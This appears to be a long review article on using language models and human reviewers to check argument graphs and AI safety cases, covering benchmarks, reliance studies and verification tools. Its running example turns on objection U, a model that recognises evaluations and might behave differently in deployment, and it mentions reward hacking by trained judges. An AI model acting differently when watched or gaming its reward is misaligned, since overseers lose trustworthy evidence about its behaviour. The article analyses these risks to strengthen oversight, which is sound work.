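The detail also helps a reviewer judge the proposed remedy. In one worked example, a drone combines radar, optical sensors and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. But when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors, and the drone may switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The remedy on the card is to stop the optical sensor from pointing too close to the sun. That deals with glare, but the card also lists cloud and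 radar clutter as causes. A reviewer can see the mismatch because the causes and the remedy are side by side. The card also states that the drone could still miss an aircraft.

Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users, and they warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors choose or omit defeaters to make a case look stronger than it is. A language model makes this easier because it could produce 50 minor objections in a few minutes, each with a convincing reply. The case would then look thoroughly tested even if U were missing, so the number of defeaters a safety case has answered is a poor measure of its strength.

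### False alarms and missed objections

RoastMyPost is a public tool that uses language models to check essays for factual errors, fallacies and other faults. Its makers report a significant rate of false positives and describe the fallacy checker as overly critical. They recommend using the tool to flag possible problems for a person to review, and advise against treating its results as authoritative in public. One early user complained that it had marked an essay's main thesis as false and cited as proof the arguments that the essay was trying to refute. A model looking for missed objections therefore needs to check whether the author has already answered an objection before raising it.

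Missed objections are harder to count than false alarms, which someone can reject after reading each suggestion. Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so their ratings don't measure what share of the real defeaters the models found. We also can't tell from an average usefulness of 3 out of 5 how many suggestions an expert would accept, since one excellent objection can offset several useless ones in the average.

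A better test would start with a safety case that experts have already criticised. The researcher would delete the experts' defeaters, ask a model for objections, and check how many of the deleted defeaters it finds. Suppose the experts had found 20 defeaters, and the model made 60 suggestions that included 12 of them. It would have missed 40 percent. Someone would need to review the other 48 suggestions, because some might be real objections that the experts missed. The case would also have to be new or private, because otherwise the model might reproduce the published criticism from its training data.

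For a new argument, no expert list exists, but two separate reviews can give a rough estimate of how many objections both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten real objections and another finds eight, with four in common. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40 percent. If the second reviewer also found 40 percent of all the real objections, there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they missed about six.

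This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every objection is equally easy to find. Two runs of the same model probably aren't independent. If they shared seven objections instead of four, the calculation would give a total of about 11. The runs would have found 11 between them, so the search would look finished even if both had missed the other nine.

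## Can a model judge premises and arguments that logic does not settle?

Language models can check many factual premises against sources, and their ratings of contested arguments agree fairly well with those of a few experts. But when the experts disagree about how much a reason counts, a model's rating adds another opinion and does not settle the question.

Even when a graph has no invalid steps, a model checking it still has to judge how probable the premises are. A valid step guarantees only that the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises all being true. GAAR's reconstructions have about eight premises on average. If each of the eight is 95 percent probable and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95^8, or about 66 percent. Without independence, it could be as low as 60 percent, because if no two premises can be false at once, their 5 percent chances of error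 add up to 40 percent. For defeasible steps, the model also has to judge how strongly the premises would support the conclusion if they were all true.

### Factual and contested premises

P2, that this model passed the evaluation, is a factual premise because the test report settles it. Suppose the developer adds the premise that any model that refuses harmful requests is safe enough to release. A critic could accept every test result and still reject this premise, perhaps because such a model might give dangerous medical advice in reply to an innocent question.

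*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if nobody has realistic access to the right answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Whether humans have free will is one example. Scientists know how to investigate whether a chemical causes cancer, so that question is not conceptual, even if nobody knows the answer yet. Many topics raise both kinds of question. Whether a list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself is a mathematical question, but which requirements a good system should meet is a conceptual one.

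The developer's premises range from one type to the other:

| Premise | What would settle it | What a model can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| P2: this model passed the evaluation | The test report | Find the passage and quote it |
| P1: every model that passed refused the harmful requests | The records of every such model, plus a decision about what counts as refusing | Separate clear refusals from borderline answers |
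| P3: in deployment, this model will respond as it did in the evaluation | Nothing before release, though a blind trial would give some evidence | Estimate a probability |
| Any model that refuses harmful requests is safe enough to release | No record or experiment | Give arguments for and against, and rate them |

P1 would be easier to check if it were split into two claims: that the graders recorded a refusal for every harmful request, and that every response they recorded as a refusal really was a refusal. A reader could then check the first claim against the graders' records and argue about the second.

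### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents a score for how well models handle conceptual questions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the score with Anthropic. The index combines three tests.

**LMCA** (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) contains 560 texts that take a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of the arguments. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and risks from advanced AI. The experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Two of these are centrality, which is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength, which is how far the argument refutes those claims. Their product is the share of a reader's confidence in the position that the argument should remove. In one example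 from the rubric, two independent reasons each have a 50 percent chance of being true, and either would establish the conclusion, so the conclusion is 75 percent probable. Refuting one reason lowers this to 50 percent, so an attack on that reason has a centrality of one-third. In the developer's graph, the objection U (this model can tell when someone is evaluating it) attacks the only step that leads to C2, so its centrality is close to 1 and any dispute would be about its strength.

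According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores differences of scale, so a model that gave every objection exactly half the experts' rating would score 100. A high score therefore shows that a model can tell stronger objections from weaker ones, but its rating of any single objection could still be far from the experts' average.

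ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, one instance of a model estimates the probability of A, and another estimates the probability of A and B. The second estimate must not be higher, because A is true whenever A and B both are. Other items compare preferences. Models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints for the test, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

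**DTBench** (Decision Theory Benchmark) has 407 multiple-choice questions about cases in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do. For instance, if two copies of a program face the same choice, each copy's decision is evidence about the other's. These questions have correct answers. Another 130 questions, about which decision theory a model favours, don't count towards the index.

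LMCA makes up 60 percent of the index and the other two tests 20 percent each. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August, 73.6. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even ideal ratings would score only about 85 on LMCA, so the highest achievable index score is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Even with full marks on the other two tests, Opus 5 would have needed at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so newer models such as Opus 5.5 have probably scored higher.

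Scores on DTBench were close to the ceiling, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98 percent of the questions correctly. The best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were well below those benchmarks' ceilings. Models were therefore better at working out what follows in a fully described decision problem than at judging how much an objection weakens its target.

Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest mistakes on an earlier version of LMCA when it rated a critique of an argument that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. The argument's example has two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Opus 4 rated it 0.9 overall, but three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise only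 reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. A better critique, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, locates the moral claim in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Both critiques correctly deny that the example derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, but in a graph the first one would attack the wrong premise.

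### What agreement with a few experts shows

Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and more than half have only one rating, so the LMCA score largely measures agreement with Cooper.

There is good evidence that Cooper's ratings reflect more than personal taste. Four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques from the earlier version of the dataset. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right still largely agreed on the critique's strength. This supports the idea behind the dataset, that people can agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on the answer to a philosophical question.

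GPT-5, the best model at the time, was further from the experts' final average rating than any expert had been before the discussion. Its average error was 0.169, while the experts' ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because their revised ratings went into the average.

For a contested premise, the disagreements that discussion could not resolve matter more. One position in the dataset is that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, and that the state should relocate households if quotas fail. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about how far the position already accounted for this loss of choice. A model that answered 0.42, the average of their ratings, would only have found a compromise between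 them.

Agreement with these experts also doesn't show that a model can establish facts. The rubric allows raters to use an uninformed guess about an empirical claim that is hard to verify, and it gives no credit for appeals to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false". That rule is reasonable in philosophy, but in a safety argument an engineer's testimony about how a test was run may be the best evidence available.

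A model could also do quite well by using style to recognise who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers are almost always strong.

### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether a smaller model can learn to rate arguments as the experts do. Qwen 3.6-27B reads a critique and gives it a digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve around the expert's rating, so near misses received only a small penalty.

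The researchers measured how often the judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the experts had rated further apart. On critiques it had not seen in training, the trained judge closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had stopped the training early. When they trained four times as long on one of their five data splits, the error fell from 0.111 before any training to 0.053.

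Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them an average rating of 0.72 and rated 29 percent of them at 0.9 or above. It rated only 10 percent of 42 equally weak critiques by people that high. After training, it rated no critique in either group at 0.9 or above.

When one model suggests objections to a graph and another ranks them, an untrained judge may put a fluent but worthless objection near the top. The figures probably overstate the problem, though, since the dataset's builders chose some of the model-written critiques because other models had overrated them.

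The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorised phrases. It could still depend on superficial features that survive rewording. It also learns only to predict these experts' ratings, so it may pick up any biases they share. The researchers hope to use such judges to train models to argue better, but expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

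### Probabilities that contradict each other

Even without an answer key, a reader can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the standard rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) mentions the classical reason for caring about this, which is that anyone who breaks the rules is open to a sure loss. Suppose a model puts A at 60 percent and "A and B" at 70 percent, and someone bets at those odds. They pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A and B are both true, and sell for 60 cents a ticket worth a dollar if A is true. They start 10 cents down and can never get it back, because whenever the ticket they bought pays out, the one they sold does too.

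The valid step in the developer's graph allows a simple check of a model's probabilities. Suppose a model puts P1 at 95 percent and P2 at 98 percent. The chance that at least one of them is false is then at most 7 percent, so C1 must be at least 93 percent probable. If the model, asked separately, puts C1 at 85 percent, its probabilities are inconsistent. Lowering P1 to 87 percent, lowering P2 to 90 percent, or raising C1 to 93 percent would each fix this, but the probabilities alone can't show which change is right. For example, the model may have thought of polite but helpful answers only when it considered C1, in which case P1 is too high.

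U calls for a different check. The probability of C2 must equal its probability if U is true and its probability if U is false, each weighted by how likely that case is. Suppose the model puts U at 40 percent, and C2 at 50 percent if U is true and 90 percent if it is false:

```
C2 = 0.40 x 0.50 + 0.60 x 0.90 = 0.74
```

But when asked directly, the model puts C2 at 80 percent. Changing any one of the four estimates can remove the contradiction:

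| Estimate | Original | Value that removes the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| C2, asked directly | 80% | 74% |
| U | 40% | 25% |
| C2 if U is true | 50% | 65% |
| C2 if U is false | 90% | 100% |

The last change is hard to believe, since it would make C2 certain whenever the model can't recognise a test. The other three are reasonable, and choosing among them requires evidence about this model, such as the results of a blind trial.

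*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on this rule, the law of total probability. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and gave the probabilities in separate conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from the figures implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively.

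The records also determined the correct probabilities, so Potash could compare coherence with accuracy. For every model, the direct answers tended to be less accurate where they differed more from the estimates built from the parts. This is partly automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Breaking a question down doesn't always give the better estimate. The direct answer was usually the less accurate one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro it was usually the estimate built from the parts.

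Rewording the questions is worth trying before changing the graph. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large contradictions on average, but GLM's mostly depended on the wording, so averaging its answers across several wordings would reduce them. More of Gemini's persisted however Potash phrased the question.

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. A model that put U at 1 percent and adjusted its other probabilities to match would pass every check above, even if a blind trial had shown that it recognises tests nearly every time.

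### Do disputes turn on anything a map can show?

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) explains why he always rejects grant applications for argument-mapping projects. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if this is true, "lockdowns are bad" doesn't follow until someone has measured the harm, compared it with the benefits of a particular lockdown and adopted some theory of what is good. Someone who opposes lockdowns on civil rights grounds may think the comparison is irrelevant.

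Alexander also argues that disputes rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy. People who have to give up a false fact usually continue the argument on other grounds. He recalls a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI, a dispute in which neither side had made an obvious mistake. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, while others distrust theoretical arguments and start by assuming that things rarely change very rapidly.

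Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public debates, replied to Alexander in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a text that Claude rewrote in Alexander's style for fun. Joyce argues that the questions about lockdowns are exactly what a map should contain, each as a node with its own evidence and objections. The Society Library's maps use more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable", and can include probabilities. Its map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. Joyce agrees with Alexander, however, that most real disagreements are ultimately about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves.

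Joyce is right about the lockdown example. The step from "lockdowns hurt the economy" to "lockdowns are bad" is defeasible and has several implicit premises, which are easier to ask for in a graph than in prose. Alexander's complaint that a map presents every argument as a strict deduction applies only to maps with a single kind of link.

Alexander notes that attacking a speaker's character is technically a fallacy, but that a known liar's record is still useful evidence about the liar's claims. A graph can also include that record as an undercutter, like Simon's remark that Herbert the ornithologist is incompetent. A model that only looked for named fallacies might wrongly reject Simon's remark.

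Alexander's worry about complexity is more serious. The Diablo Canyon map took about 8,000 hours of research, roughly 80 minutes per item, and was unfinished when the grant ran out. With language models, such maps take much less work to build, and Joyce reports newer ones ten times the size, but nobody can take in a whole map that large. Joyce lists organisations that have asked for the Society Library's help, including a think tank and OpenAI's policy team, but gives no test of whether the maps led to better decisions. Alexander's objection that few people want to argue more rigorously matters less here, since a developer can use a graph to check a safety argument without an opponent.

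The objection about weighing still mostly holds. Suppose two people both give an intelligence explosion a 5 percent chance at first. One thinks the theoretical argument would be ten times as likely to look this convincing in a world where an explosion is coming as in one where it isn't. The other, who has seen many clever theories fail, thinks it would be only one and a half times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the first should now give an explosion a probability of about 34 percent and the second about 7 percent. Their maps could contain the same claims and links, and both sets of probabilities are coherent. Putting the numbers on the map shows that they disagree about how far to trust theoretical arguments, which is better than arguing about everything at once. But the map can't show which number is right, and a third number supplied by a model would need just as much justification.

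## What should people check, and how should the model's help be arranged?

People should record their own judgement of the important steps before they see the model's. Then they should decide whether each of the model's flags is correct and read some of the steps it didn't flag. The order matters because people often go along with a model when it is wrong, and a fluent explanation can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

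### What happens when the AI is wrong

The experiment closest to checking an inference step used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group of 20 saw only the answers, and each of the other three groups saw something extra.

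| Extra help | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the people who read the model's explanations beat the model's score of 60 percent. The other three groups would have done better by copying the model's answers. Even the people who read the explanations corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes. No group worked without the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of this help was better than no help.

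The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. They had 27 people answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent with the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) with the explanation. Confidence barely changed when people saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. Perhaps explanations helped more on the LSAT because readers can more easily find mistakes in a written argument about a written passage.

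Explanations can also do harm. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people with no help. Showing people a debate between two opposing outputs, or only search results, avoided this harm. But neither helped when the AI was right, so people may have ignored them.

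*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, which a system would normally pass to a person. One kind of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions that the model got right. On the 76 that it got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

People miss small errors more often than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose which legal provision to cite in a report of illegal online content. They recovered from an irrelevant suggestion much more often than from one that was nearly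 right. In an argument graph, a small error might be "every" where the author meant "most", so reviewers should look specifically for such changes.

### Leaving the verdict to the person

A model seems to help people more when it gives them evidence to weigh instead of a judgement. In the experiment on illegal content, some participants got "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, their odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high as with a conventional explanation. For example, if accuracy with conventional explanations were 20 percent, odds 11 times as high would mean about 73 percent. The true factor could plausibly be from 4 to 28.

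Asking questions is another way to do this. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested how well about 200 people could judge whether statements were logically sound. They spotted flawed statements better when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong and why. For the developer's step from C1 (this model refused the harmful requests in the evaluation) to C2 (it will refuse harmful requests in deployment), the AI could ask, "Would a model that refuses in a test also refuse when nobody is testing it?" The reviewer then has to think of U, the objection that this model can tell when someone is evaluating it.

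When the model does give an explanation, it should quote its evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out the relevant parts of a source and related them to the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw none, although looser summaries had misled people in earlier studies. A model could still quote selectively, so the reviewer needs a link to the whole passage.

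A third precaution is to have people record their own judgement first. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes this as one of the "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people reason on their own before any advice appears. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did.

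The drawback is that people may then stick to a wrong answer. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their own ratings, and adopted the AI's rating in only 16 percent of the cases where it was right. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence (on a scale from 1 to 5) lowered the odds of switching to the AI's conflicting answer by about 42 percent. So when a reviewer and the model disagree, the reviewer should give a reason whether they keep their original judgement or change it.

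A label saying who wrote an argument can also distort people's judgement of its logic. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. Each person saw either no labels or the same one of four labels on every comment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the label "written by human" and 3.37 with "written by human with AI assistance", but 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. The comments came from the same collection under every label, and ratings of those without a fallacy hardly changed. Three language models gave similar ratings under every label.

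A graph tool could therefore hide whether a person or a model wrote a step while reviewers decide whether the conclusion follows. It should still show where the evidence came from when they decide whether a premise is true, because the source matters to that decision.

### LeanSide: ordinary proofs with a formal check behind them

LeanSide is a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose while software checks them in Lean. Guo, Kothari and colleagues tried it in a university linear algebra course (*LeanSide*, 2026). Language models split a student's proof into small steps, translate each step into a Lean statement and try to prove it. If Lean accepts the proof of a step, that step turns green. Another model then translates the Lean statement back into English so the student can compare it with the original step.

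This last model never receives the student's own words, because it could repeat them and hide a mistranslation. The same precaution would suit an argument graph, where a reviewer has to judge whether a formula preserves the author's meaning.

Experts graded 137 proofs from sessions with 23 students. They found 56 fully correct, 57 with at least one error, and 24 correct as far as they went but incomplete. LeanSide passed very few of the bad proofs, so a pass was strong evidence that a proof was good. It was much less reliable on the correct proofs and failed more than a quarter of them, marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

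LeanSide wrongly rejected only 4 percent of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. But proofs had eight or nine steps on average, and a proof fails if even one step is rejected. Some rejections came from unusual routes that the system's library of prepared results did not cover. Others came from details that people normally leave unstated, such as the dimensions of a matrix.

The translations were less faithful for wrong steps than for correct ones. LeanSide changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 wrong ones. In 12 cases it quietly repaired a small slip, such as a missing transpose (swapping a matrix's rows and columns), because Lean would not accept the statement otherwise. This resembles the silent correction that Cornish and colleagues found. But LeanSide displayed its interpretation, so students could notice the repair, and in 11 revisions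 they found their own mistake that way.

The students were fairly good at this comparison, even though none of them knew enough Lean to write a proof. They agreed with the experts on 87 percent of the faithful translations and 83 percent of the unfaithful ones. One student said that although the whole proof might be in doubt, "it's much easier to decide if one step is correct". But on three occasions a student missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was green and other steps had error messages. It would probably be better for people to compare the two sentences before the colour appears.

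A step can also turn green for the wrong reason. One student learned from the comments in the Lean code that a step held only because it reduced to 0 = 0. Another found that the software had used the proof's final conclusion to prove one of the steps, which made the reasoning circular. Students who were unsure of a proof became more confident once they had checked that each step meant what they intended, rather than as soon as they saw the whole proof pass.

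LeanSide had advantages that a policy argument would lack. The questions had known solutions, researchers had prepared useful lemmas for them, and every step was meant to be valid. Even so, only 61 of 97 step-level error messages identified what was wrong with the step.

### Forty steps, four of them flawed

Suppose a graph has 40 inference steps, of which 4 are flawed. An LLM reviewer catches 90 percent of flawed steps and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. These are the expected numbers:

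| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Good steps | 3.6 | 32.4 | 36 |
| Total | 7.2 | 32.8 | 40 |

Half of the 7.2 flags are false, although the reviewer is right about 90 percent of the steps. A flag raises the chance that a step is flawed from 10 to 50 percent, which is enough to justify reading the step but not deleting it or letting another model rewrite it. If only one of the 40 steps were flawed, about four in five flags would be false.

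How carefully a person reads the model's flags may matter more than how many flaws the model misses. If the person wrongly dismisses one in five genuine flags, about 0.7 flaws stay in the argument as a result, compared with the 0.4 that the model missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) proposes a suitable division of labour for published research papers, in which a model points out possible mistakes and people judge whether they are real and how serious they are.

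Each graph has many unflagged steps, and about 1.2 percent of them are flawed. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all four flaws is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, so about one graph in three would still contain an unflagged flaw.

If one of 33 unflagged steps is flawed, a person who reads 8 of them at random has only a 24 percent chance of reading the flawed one. For a single important argument, it is better to choose the steps on which the conclusion depends most. A mistake in the only step leading to C2 removes all of C2's support, but a claim with several independent reasons keeps some support if one of them fails.

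Random samples of unflagged steps help measure how often the reviewer misses flaws. If it missed half of all flaws instead of a tenth, people couldn't tell from the flags, but they would find errors more often in the sample. The sample has to be large, because if 1.2 percent of unflagged steps are flawed, a person would have to read about 245 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flaw. A team can collect that many over several graphs.

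*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) combines both kinds of reading. Experts reviewed all 29 errors that an AI judge reported and confirmed 26. They also read 18 proofs drawn at random from the 371 in one class that the judge had passed. Even if all 18 had been sound, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence would still have been 15 percent of that class, or about 57 flawed proofs.

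All three false alarms occurred because the AI judge compared the proofs with a longer published proof that also dealt with a cube, and treated the missing cube as a gap even though the statement did not require it. A similar false alarm in an argument graph would be a complaint that the developer had failed to show that the model never makes mistakes, when C2 is only about refusing harmful requests.

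A reviewer who doubts a step should also point the model to it and ask for a countermodel, even if the model has already approved the whole argument. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), models at first endorsed incorrect proofs from economics papers, but they did much better once the researcher, who already knew where an error was, pointed to the suspicious part.

### Keeping the model's changes as proposals

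In GroundWork, the system with typed nodes and links described at the start, a person can add, relabel or delete a node directly, but the model can only record suggestions. Each suggestion stays outside the working graph until a person accepts it with an operation called PROMOTE. Vink and colleagues also keep the graph extracted from the source documents fixed, so that nobody can overwrite the original record while revising the argument.

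In GroundWork, every node stores its origin, the passage or context it came from, and a person's assessment, such as "confirmed" or "questioned". If someone changes the graph after the model has summarised it, GroundWork marks the summary as out of date. A reviewer can also set aside a piece of evidence to see how much support a claim loses.

In one worked scenario, a researcher claims that adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing treatment helps patients. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and 4 against, but the researcher sees that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. The only trial result among the four opposing pieces shows no added benefit. In that trial, 27.7 percent of patients responded to the combination and 36.0 percent to the existing treatment alone. The claim depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to patients. None of the sources states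 this warrant, and GroundWork labels it as inferred. The researcher then narrows the claim to mice.

The scenario was a demonstration by the system's builders. They also interviewed four professionals for about an hour each, first asking how they work and then guiding them through the system. The interviews didn't test whether people using GroundWork reach better conclusions or catch more errors.

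They did show that a count of supporting evidence leaves out how much weight each piece deserves. The lawyer gave one Supreme Court ruling more weight than any number of lower-court rulings, and the immunologist discounted papers that had not been peer reviewed. Vink and colleagues conclude that a graph should record the role of a piece of evidence separately from its weight. The consultant worried about losing the understanding that comes from sorting through documents by hand. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects finished proposals may never learn the argument well enough to notice what is missing.

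*ArgueMapper Assistant*, by Lenz and Bergmann, describes an editor from Trier University and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and gives some figures for the trade-off between speed and care. In the editor, a model can suggest the claims, the main conclusion or the links, and a person corrects each stage before starting the next. Three computer science students each turned 15 news articles into graphs by hand and then another 15 with the assistant. Two of the students then looked for errors in graphs they had not made.

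| Per 1,000 characters of text | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average errors found | 0.79 | 0.90 |

For an article of 4,000 characters, the assistant would save about 4 minutes out of 20 and add less than half an error. Both differences are uncertain because there were only three annotators. The students always worked by hand first, so practice may account for some of the time saved. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and current ones may do better.

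The three students trusted the suggested claims but not the links, which two of them rated "not reliable". They mostly avoided generating the whole graph at once because they preferred to fix mistakes between stages. They also wanted the model to suggest too many claims, since deleting an unwanted claim is easier than noticing a missing one. The same reasoning would apply to implicit premises, provided each stays a proposal until somebody accepts it.

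Anastasiou and De Liddo (2024), in *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts*, propose a similar arrangement for recorded meetings, which they had not yet tested. A person approves or rejects every node, or sets a confidence between 0 and 100 percent, and the system logs these decisions. Any of these systems would benefit from such a log, because without one nobody can tell afterwards whether a person examined a node or approved it without looking.

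### How five checks can be enough

Zhang and colleagues ask when a person can safely accept a claim from a model that knows more than the person does. To answer this, they adapt interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The verifier makes small checks that a false claim is likely to fail, without following the prover's whole argument.

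Suppose a verifier rejects a claim the first time it fails a check, and a false claim passes each check at most half the time. The chance that a false claim passes two checks is then at most 1/4, and the chance that it passes five is at most 1/32, or about 3.1 percent. Four checks would not guarantee a chance below 5 percent, because 1/16 is 6.25 percent.

Multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers, has a check with this property. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The model can't tailor C to r, because the verifier picks r after seeing C.

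The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The claim must be definitely true or false, and neither the claim nor the records behind it may change during the review.
- The limit of one half must hold for every check, whatever the model answers and whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- The person must carry out each check correctly with at least a known probability.
- The person must fix the number of passes needed for acceptance in advance.

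The third condition is easy to overlook. If the person carries out each check correctly only 90 percent of the time, and a botched check might pass a false claim, then the limit on a false claim's chance of passing one check rises from 50 to 55 percent. Over five checks the limit is 0.55^5, or 5.03 percent, which just misses the target. Mistakes can also make a true claim fail. Even if the model always answers properly, a true claim is then guaranteed only a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of passing all five checks. A sixth check would restore the protection against false claims but lower this guarantee further.

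In their example, Zhang and colleagues compare five random checks with one direct multiplication of the matrices. They assume that a person does the direct multiplication correctly 93.8 percent of the time and each small check about 99.1 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, a person would accept a false claim at most 3.3 percent of the time with the five checks and at most 6.2 percent of the time with direct multiplication. But direct multiplication accepts true claims slightly more often, and it would meet both targets if it were half as demanding as they assume. No people took part in their simulations, so nobody has measured these rates.

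Most argument graphs don't meet the second condition. Suppose 1 of 40 steps is flawed and a person picks one of the 40 at random for each check. Each check would miss the flaw 39 times out of 40, and it would take 119 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5 percent. Reading all 40 steps once would be quicker. Asking the model "are you sure?" five times gives no guarantee, because there is no known limit on how often it would defend a false claim convincingly.

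The model's answers to follow-up questions can also steer the person away from the flaw. Zhang and colleagues allow such questions if every round has a fixed chance of being a random check instead. If that chance is one half and the random check catches a false claim half the time, a false claim passes a round at most 75 percent of the time. The person then needs 11 rounds to bring the chance that a false claim passes them all below 5 percent.

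Splitting an argument into small checks also risks an unreliable combined verdict. This happened in experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020), which Zhang and colleagues recount, where each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgements varied widely. Somebody should therefore also read the whole argument.

### A review of the developer's argument

The developer's graph is small enough for people to read in full. The review needs four people: the developer, two reviewers who had no part in the argument, and an engineer with access to the test records. A fifth, the release manager, makes the final decision. The exact checks come before the model's review, as Bąba and Chudziak propose.

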